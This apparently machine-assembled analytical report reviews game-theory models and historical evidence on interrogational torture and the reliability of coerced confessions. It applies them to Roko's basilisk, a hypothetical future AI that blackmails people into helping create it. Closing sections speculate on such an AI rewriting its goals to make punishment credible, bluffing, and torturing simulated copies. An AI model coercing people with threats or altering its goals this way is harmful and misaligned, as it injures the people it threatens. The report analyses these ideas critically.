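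If waterboarding is also available, the torturer will want to switch to it once the suspect has talked, since he then knows that she is informed and that the threat alone will work. By talking she would lose 3 in total, 1 in the first period and 2 in the second, but by holding out she would lose only 2, so she refuses. His best option is then to wait for the last period and threaten waterboarding, which gives him an expected gain of 0.95. He would be better off if waterboarding were impossible. Baliga and Ely find that this problem can be avoided when there is no deadline, because the suspect can respond to a switch by refusing to say more.

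*Torture* (Ely and Baliga, 2010), an earlier version of their work, reached the more general conclusion that more intense torture leaves the torturer worse off if the torture is to go on long enough. Marginal Revolution's *Jeff Ely on torture and commitment* (2010) quotes Ely's explanation of the underlying problem. If torture quickly makes people talk, the torturer will quickly give up on anyone who doesn't, and then nobody has a reason to talk.

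### Money, courts and sadists

Schelling's house buyer made his refusal believable by arranging to forfeit money if he broke it. A torturer can't easily do the same, because a court would have to verify what happened in a secret interrogation. He can't easily build a reputation either, because future suspects can't see whether he kept his word to earlier ones. Making torture public would not solve the problem. Baliga and Ely expect that voters would demand more torture for a suspect who had begun to talk and an end to it for one who seemed innocent.

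A government could hire someone who slightly enjoys torture. He would go on torturing a silent suspect even if he were sure she knew nothing, so the threat to continue would be credible. But he would also torture her in every period when he wasn't getting information, so she would have to ration her answers to keep him satisfied. If he enjoyed torture enough, he would not ask questions at all. The government could also dismiss him, and would want to once the suspect had stayed silent for long enough. If she expected this, hiring him would not make the threat credible.

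Paying for information works better in the model, provided that torture is impossible. An ignorant suspect can't collect the money, and each further demand requires a further payment, so the buyer has no incentive to exploit someone who has started to talk. Small, frequent payments work as well as large ones. But if torture remains available, the buyer will prefer to threaten it once the suspect reveals that she is informed, because he expects her to give in without being paid or tortured.

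### Schiemann's eight outcomes

Schiemann uses a separate model to test the claim that torture can produce reliable information while remaining rare, limited and confined to the guilty. The detainee may be innocent, may have information and be willing to talk under threat, or may have information and be determined never to talk. The interrogator may be pragmatic or sadistic. To be generous to supporters of torture, Schiemann assumes that the interrogator is in fact pragmatic, dislikes torturing people, and won't torture someone he thinks is innocent, but the detainee can't be sure of this.

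The interrogator is uncertain as well. He doesn't know whether a silent detainee is innocent, or whether one who has talked is holding something back. He may ask open questions, such as where a safe house is, or leading ones that suggest the answer. An innocent person can't answer the open question, but she can say yes to a leading one. The combinations of beliefs and questions produce these eight outcomes:

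| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Complete information, selective torture | She tells him everything, and he believes her and stops. |
| Incomplete information, selective torture | She hides something, but he believes her and stops. |
| Complete information, surprise torture | She tells him everything, but he thinks she is hiding more and tortures her. |
| Incomplete information, surprise torture | She hides something, and he suspects it and tortures her. |
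| Ambiguous information, selective torture | She says yes to a leading question, and he can't tell whether she knows. |
| False confirmation, selective torture | She says yes, and he accepts the answer although he knows she is innocent. |
| No information, torture | She doesn't trust his promise and stays silent, so he tortures her. |
| No information, no torture | She stays silent, and he thinks she is probably innocent. |

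Only two of the eight yield full information, and in one of those he tortures her after she has nothing left to tell. In seven of the eight, he tortures at least one type of detainee. "Selective" means that he spares someone who gives him what he wants but tortures someone who doesn't. He therefore also tortures innocent people who can't answer an open question, because if he spared those who stayed silent, nobody would have a reason to talk. Like Baliga and Ely, but by another route, Schiemann concludes that to make informed people talk, the interrogator has to be willing to torture people who know nothing.

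The willing detainee talks only if she thinks the interrogator is likely enough to keep his promise. Her threshold is the value of her information divided by the pain of the torture. If she values keeping the information secret at 30 and avoiding the torture at 100, she talks only if she thinks there is at least a 30 percent chance that he is pragmatic. This is the same ratio as Ellsberg's critical risk. Doubling the pain lowers the threshold to 15 percent, which gives the interrogator a reason to become more brutal. Harsher torture can make people talk in this model, though Schiemann cites neuroscientific evidence that extreme pain may damage the memories an interrogator wants.

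Schiemann's estimates of how often torture works are less convincing. He points out that at most four of the eight outcomes yield any valuable information, and that nobody would call a surgical procedure reliable if it worked only half the time. Only two of the eight yield full information. But nothing in the model makes the eight outcomes equally likely. He also represents the players' three main beliefs as the sides of a cube, and estimates that less than a quarter of its volume represents cases where someone gives full information and isn't tortured. That fraction is a probability only if every combination of beliefs is equally common, which he doesn't show. His argument that the threat requires torturing innocents doesn't depend on either calculation.

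### Whether a tortured person is making choices

Schiemann used game theory in his earlier article, *Interrogational Torture*, because he thought there were no reliable, systematic data on whether torture works. The political theorist Dustin Howes objects to this approach in *Torture Is Not a Game* (2012). He argues that torture attacks a person's capacity to choose, so treating it mainly as strategic interaction between two players is misleading. He describes prisoners at Guantánamo Bay whom guards kept awake for up to 96 hours or locked in spaces too small to stand in. Howes also thinks that the historical evidence already shows torture to be a poor way of gathering intelligence, and that formal models may encourage officials to try to perfect it.

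Schiemann (2012), in *Political Theory Is Not a Game*, replied that victims' own accounts describe choices. Henri Alleg recalled that when French paratroopers gave him electric shocks in Algeria in 1957, he had one clear idea, to tell them nothing. When they threatened to bring his wife from France and torture her, he struggled to separate the real danger from "the blackmailer's bluff". Schiemann also addressed the danger of helping torturers. He said that he was answering a model the American government already relied on, and that it was better to expose that model's assumptions.

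Alleg's account shows that some people can still reason about threats under torture, but not that most can. Schiemann later conceded that some victims may talk because they have lost control, and suggested that a model could still describe their behavior "as if" they had calculated. This is reasonable if their behavior matches the model's predictions, which would need to be checked. Torture that leaves a person unable to respond to reasons would be as useless to an interrogator as it was to the robber in Parfit's story.

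The models may fit the time between torture sessions better than the sessions themselves. In another comment on Schiemann's 2017 article, the psychologists Laurence and Emily Alison report that two designers of the CIA's program claimed to have got information from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed after waterboarding him, when he could talk to prevent more of it. If so, he talked because of the threat of future torture. Roko's reader also faces a threat of future torture, but hasn't already been tortured.

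### Roko's AI as a torturer

Neither Baliga and Ely nor Schiemann discusses a future AI, and the comparison that follows is this report's own.

In Baliga and Ely's model, a torturer loses his reason to continue as silence persuades him that the suspect has nothing to give. Roko's AI would know from the start that nobody has anything to give, because once it exists, nobody can go back and help create it sooner. A human torturer who loses very little by continuing might do so for a small chance of an answer. If a period of torture is a thousandth as bad for him as for the suspect, a chance of about one in a thousand is enough. But the AI has no chance of getting past help out of anyone, so even a tiny loss is a reason not to torture.

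In the model, the torturer can also demand an answer now and commit himself to one period of torture if he doesn't get it. Everything he gains depends on this limited power to commit. Roko's AI can't do even this while people are deciding whether to help, because it doesn't exist yet.

A torturer's promise to spare a suspect who talks is hard to believe, because her talking gives the torturer a reason to want more from her. The AI's promise to spare those who helped create it is more credible. Someone who helped has shown that fear works on her, but a superintelligent system that already exists would probably have little use for her savings, so it would have no reason to break its promise and torture her. By default, though, it would have no reason to torture people who refused either, so the promise gives her no reason to help.

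Her own fear might still increase the demand before the AI exists. Roko's threat concerned people who failed to give *all* their disposable income. Someone who gives a tenth of hers may wonder whether the AI would punish her for keeping the rest, and nobody can tell her when she has done enough. She also can't tell whether the AI would be pragmatic or would torture people for its own satisfaction, in which case helping it might not save her.

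The comparison between the AI and an interrogator is imperfect because the AI would be punishing past conduct, not seeking information. An interrogator tortures innocent people because he can't tell ignorance from defiance. If the AI had good enough records, it could tell who had understood the argument and refused. The records would help it choose whom to punish but would not give it a reason to punish them.

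The AI might also have ways to bind itself that a human torturer doesn't. The post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the methods that AI systems could use to commit themselves in a world with several powerful AIs, and describes practical problems with those methods. An AI might, for instance, rewrite its goals so that it wanted to punish refusers as an end in itself. This would be like hiring the sadist and giving up the power to dismiss him. The new goal would have to apply only to refusers. Otherwise, the AI's promise to spare those who helped would fail as the sadist's does.

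Only an AI that already cared about influencing earlier predictions of itself would have a reason to make this change. People living now couldn't check whether it had made it, just as a torturer's next suspect can't check how he treated the last one. The AI would therefore still have an incentive to bluff.

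## Whether statements made under torture can be believed

A torturer whose threats get answers still has to decide whether to believe those answers. The usual objection to torture is that people in enough pain will say anything to make it stop. If someone would have made a statement whether or not it was true, hearing it gives the interrogator hardly any more reason to believe it, though it may still be true.

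### What a confession adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a confession should count. The odds that a suspect is guilty after she confesses equal the odds before she confessed, multiplied by the chance that a guilty person would confess and divided by the chance that an innocent person would.

Suppose an interrogator tortures 100 guilty people and 100 innocent people, and 90 of the guilty and 80 of the innocent confess. Of the 170 confessions, 90 are true, or about 53 percent. Each suspect already had a 50 percent chance of being guilty, so he learns almost nothing from a confession, even though 90 percent of the guilty confessed.

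Now suppose he asks for something an innocent person is unlikely to know, such as where the stolen money is. Forty of the guilty name the right place, and one innocent person guesses it. A suspect who answers correctly is now about 98 percent likely to be guilty. Fewer of the guilty have told him anything useful, but a correct answer is much stronger evidence of guilt.

The result also depends on whom he has arrested. The last column of the table starts from Rejali's estimate of at least 15 innocent people for every insurgent in the Battle of Algiers. The other figures are illustrative.

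| What the suspect says | Guilty who say it | Innocent who say it | Chance of guilt, from an even start | From 1 in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I did it" | 90% | 80% | 53% | 7% |
| The correct hidden detail | 40% | 1% | 98% | 73% |

He learns much less when a suspect fails to give the detail. Sixty of the guilty and 99 of the innocent fail, so a suspect who fails is still 38 percent likely to be guilty.

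### Information that can be checked

In *Evidence Gained from Torture*, the mathematician James Franklin (2009) answers the usual objection by arguing that evidence from torture will tend to be reliable if the interrogator can check it independently and stops only when the check succeeds. By "reliable" he means quite probably true and worth adding to other evidence, a much lower standard than a criminal court's. He explains that medieval jurists already knew torture could produce false confessions, and thought the judge should confirm the facts. If a man admitted to a killing and said he had hidden the knife under a particular tree, the court should have the spot dug up before believing him.

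The argument is sound within its limits, but its condition for stopping the torture is terrible for innocent people. In the example, 99 of the 100 innocent people don't know where the money is, so nothing they could say would end the torture.

The Visigoths, an early Germanic people, had a safeguard of this sort in their law code, according to the economist David Friedman in *Torture: An Old Issue*. The accuser had to give the judge details of the crime that an innocent person would not know, and the judge accepted a confession only if it matched them. If the accuser had made the details public, the judge could not have the suspect tortured, since anyone could then repeat them.

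Friedman points out that the method depends on honest interrogators. If they let slip the hiding place and 30 of the 100 innocent people repeat it, someone who gives the correct answer is only 57 percent likely to be guilty. He sees this as a reason to record every interrogation. Leading questions cause the same problem. Schiemann notes that a "yes" to a suggested address can't supply new information, because its value depends entirely on whether the interrogator had the right address. A detainee who knows the real address can also say "yes" to a wrong one.

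Franklin writes that in practice, the courts of late medieval and Renaissance Europe used torture mainly for crimes such as heresy, treason and witchcraft, which often left no physical evidence. Tens of thousands of people died in the witch hunts for a crime nobody had committed. Courts might "check" a confession against what alleged accomplices said under torture. But if each confession has the same weight as in the first row of the table, three independent confessions would together raise an even chance to only 59 percent. If the interrogators suggested the same names to all three people, their agreement is even weaker evidence.

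Interrogators can also be unable to check an answer even when the question has a true one. After the bombing of Hiroshima, the Japanese secret police tortured a captured American fighter pilot, Marcus McDilda, to find out how many atomic bombs his country had. He knew nothing about them, but he told his captors that there were 100 and that Tokyo and Kyoto would be bombed next.

### The Inquisition's records

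Reliable figures on how often torture produces the truth are scarce. Bloche's *Toward a Science of Torture?* argues that rival anecdotes have driven the debate, and that science can't settle it because the necessary comparisons would be unethical and impossible to do rigorously. Governments that torture seldom publish their records. But the Spanish Inquisition kept detailed records, which the political scientist Ron Hassner has used to compare what people said under torture with what others said without it.

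*The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a blog post on Hassner's paper *The Cost of Torture*, describes a manuscript from Toledo that records 1,046 cases between 1575 and 1610. The court tortured 123 of the suspects, and 29 percent of them, or about 36 people, confessed. Each of these confessions matched what the court already knew closely enough to convict. Of the suspects the court did not torture, 42 percent confessed. The court saved torture for suspects it believed were withholding evidence, so the lower rate doesn't mean that torture made people less willing to talk.

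The inquisitors usually asked no questions. They brought a prisoner from her cell, ordered her to tell the truth without naming the charges, and sent her back, sometimes for years, if she stayed silent. An interrogator who asks nothing is less likely to give the answer away. The paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020) reproduces, calls the resulting information "often reliable", because witnesses inside and outside the torture chamber gave matching accounts of people, places and events. The inquisitors were still skeptical of it.

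Inquisitors also rarely learned anything new from torture. Hassner (2022), in an account of his book *Anatomy of Torture*, describes the trials of twelve members of a secret Jewish community in Mexico. One of them, Violante Rodríguez, refused to name anyone after her arrest in April 1595. Three people had already informed on her, and more did so over the next nine months. The court tortured her in January 1596, and she incriminated five people, including her daughter. Across the twelve trials, torture produced no names that other witnesses had not already given. The court was close to certain before the torture began, so by Bayes' rule even a reliable confession could not change its view much.

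The historian François Soyer (2017) reads the Inquisition's history very differently and considers testimony under torture highly unreliable, and often false or invented. He describes how a series of trials for sacrilege in Alicante and Valencia in 1539 and 1540 collapsed when more than forty defendants retracted confessions made after torture. He adds that historians now doubt much of the evidence against supposed secret Jews, and that an eighteenth-century Portuguese critic called the Inquisition a "factory" that turned real Christians into Jews.

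Soyer's objection weakens some of the matching accounts. People who had known each other for years could guess which names the court wanted, and even witnesses who had not been tortured knew that they might be. If two prisoners merely accused the same person, their agreement is therefore weak evidence. Matching details are harder to explain this way. Pedro Rodríguez Saz, whom the inquisitors tortured in Mexico City in 1596, listed the people who had fasted with him, the house where they met, and the fish, chickpeas, eggs and fruit he ate that night. If other witnesses independently described the same gathering, it probably took place.

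### Modern interrogations

*How Torture Fails* (Einolf, 2022) examines the testimony of 57 people who survived torture in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Most said they had given up nothing, because the regime needed confessions to convict them and talking would only bring more torture. Some innocent people gave false confessions. Some who had worked against the regime told the truth at first, then added false information when the torture continued.

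Of the 31 who said they had acted against the regime, 12 (39 percent) said they had given accurate information. This is close to the 40 percent in the example, but it is the share of people who gave any accurate information, not the share of statements that were true. The figure also relies on the memories of survivors, who may be ashamed to admit that they informed on a friend.

The US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in a 2014 report that the harshest methods the CIA used to interrogate terrorism suspects after September 11, 2001, had not produced critical intelligence. *Torturing Without a Parachute*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, notes that 7 of the 39 detainees subjected to these methods yielded no intelligence reports, and that many others, including Abu Zubaydah, gave false information. Schiemann, citing the committee's report, writes that more than one in five of the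 CIA program's 119 known detainees were innocent. *Fact 5*, a summary by the Center for Victims of Torture, which campaigns against torture, adds that the CIA tortured some detainees after their own interrogators had told headquarters that the detainees were cooperating.

In 2009 Dennis Blair, then director of national intelligence, wrote that interrogators who used these methods had obtained very valuable information. He and the committee could both be right, because a detainee may give valuable answers before the torture or in spite of it. Nobody knows what the same detainees would have said under ordinary questioning.

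People also disagree about Algiers. Franklin relies on the memoir of Paul Aussaresses, a French officer who tortured prisoners there on a large scale and described the need to check their information before shooting them. Franklin is convinced that true information from torture helped eliminate the city's terrorist groups, but not that Aussaresses never tortured anyone innocent. In Salon's *Does torture work?* (2004), Rejali argues that the French won by applying overwhelming force in a very confined space, not through better intelligence. Carnegie Council's *Darius Rejali* quotes him as saying, "It's not so much that torture never works," but his book *Torture and Democracy* concludes that organized torture yields poor information and sweeps up many innocent people.

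Most of the clearest successes involve a location that somebody could check. In 1994, Israeli interrogators learned from a captured driver where Hamas was holding a kidnapped soldier, Nachshon Wachsman. Franklin infers from a remark by the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, that they had tortured the driver severely. The location was correct, but Wachsman died in the rescue attempt. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On the Ethics of Torture* discusses two kidnappings in which the police coerced the kidnapper into revealing where a child was. They found one child alive in a wooden box and the other dead.

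Franklin's main example of failure is a claim that was much harder to check. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan member of al-Qaeda, told interrogators that Iraq had trained the group in chemical and biological warfare. The American government used this claim to argue for invading Iraq. Al-Libi later said he had made it up under torture. Franklin thinks it is unclear whether he lied to end the torture or because he hoped the United States would invade.

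Cases like these show that torture can produce a true answer, but not how often it does. People remember the striking cases, and many of the accounts come from the torturers. Franklin retells an officer's own account of fighting the Tamil Tigers. When three suspects would not talk, the officer shot one dead, and the other two then revealed a bomb in a crowded railway station. Franklin grants that this is not exactly torture. Hassner, whose site *Intelligence and Interrogation* summarizes his articles, argues that no case in history even remotely resembles the ticking bomb used in the usual argument. Franklin also notices that people who think torture is wrong nearly always think it is useless, while those who would permit it think it works. This pattern suggests that many of them did not start from the evidence.

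### False confessions without torture

Experiments on ordinary police questioning have an advantage over all of this because the researchers know who is guilty. In studies of real suspects, researchers can count confessions but usually can't tell which are true, according to the protocol for a review of interrogation methods. The review, *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, covers studies up to 2023. It compares direct questioning with accusatorial methods, in which the interrogator presses the suspect to admit guilt. Across 20 studies, accusatorial methods roughly tripled the odds of a false confession. If 10 percent of innocent people would confess under direct questioning, about 25 percent would confess under accusatorial methods, or between 17 and 36 percent allowing for statistical uncertainty.

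These numbers make it more plausible that extreme pain would lead many innocent people to confess, since much milder pressure already does. They can't be applied directly to torture, because none of the participants faced it.

### Coerced words and coerced acts

None of these works considers blackmail by a future AI, and applying them to it is this report's own reasoning.

A frightened reader of Roko's argument might promise to help whether she meant it or only wanted to be left alone, so her promise would be weak evidence that she will help. But Roko's AI doesn't need to believe her, because it wants money and can check whether she sent it. The robber in Parfit's story doesn't need to believe the man with the safe either, because he can see whether the safe is open. Slave owners who whipped people for picking too little cotton checked how much they had picked by weighing it.

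The threat can therefore work even though statements made under torture are unreliable. People who say torture doesn't work usually mean it is a bad way to get information. It can still be an effective way to get labor or money, as long as whoever makes the threat can see whether the victim complies.

In Roko's version, the AI singles out people who had thought about the possibility of punishment. Bank records might show how much a person gave, but not whether she had understood the argument. Her own answer would not be reliable either, because she would deny it if she feared punishment and eventually admit it under torture, whether or not it was true.

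Suppose the AI reconstructs someone who died before it existed and tortures the copy until it says what the original would have done if she had believed the threat. (In the simulated-copy version of the basilisk, the AI makes copies to punish them, not to question them.) The copy would say whatever ended the pain. The AI could adapt the Visigothic rule by asking about a fact it had not used to build the copy, such as an entry in the woman's diary. A correct answer would be good evidence that the copy had her memories. It would not confirm what the copy said she would have done, because she never faced that choice and there is no record to check.

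Torturing the copy would be pointless. If the copy is accurate, the AI can show it Roko's argument and watch what it does. If it gave in under torture, that would reveal little about the original, who had only read about the threat. A confession from an inaccurate copy would describe someone other than the original.

Fear also makes it harder to believe people who announce that they will never give in to blackmail. Anyone who thinks that refusing deters threats has a reason to say this, including people who would give in if they were frightened enough. If 95 percent of those who would refuse make the announcement, and 85 percent of those who would give in do too, then hearing it raises the probability that someone would refuse from 50 percent to only 53 percent. What she did with her money after reading the argument would be better evidence for an AI trying to predict her.
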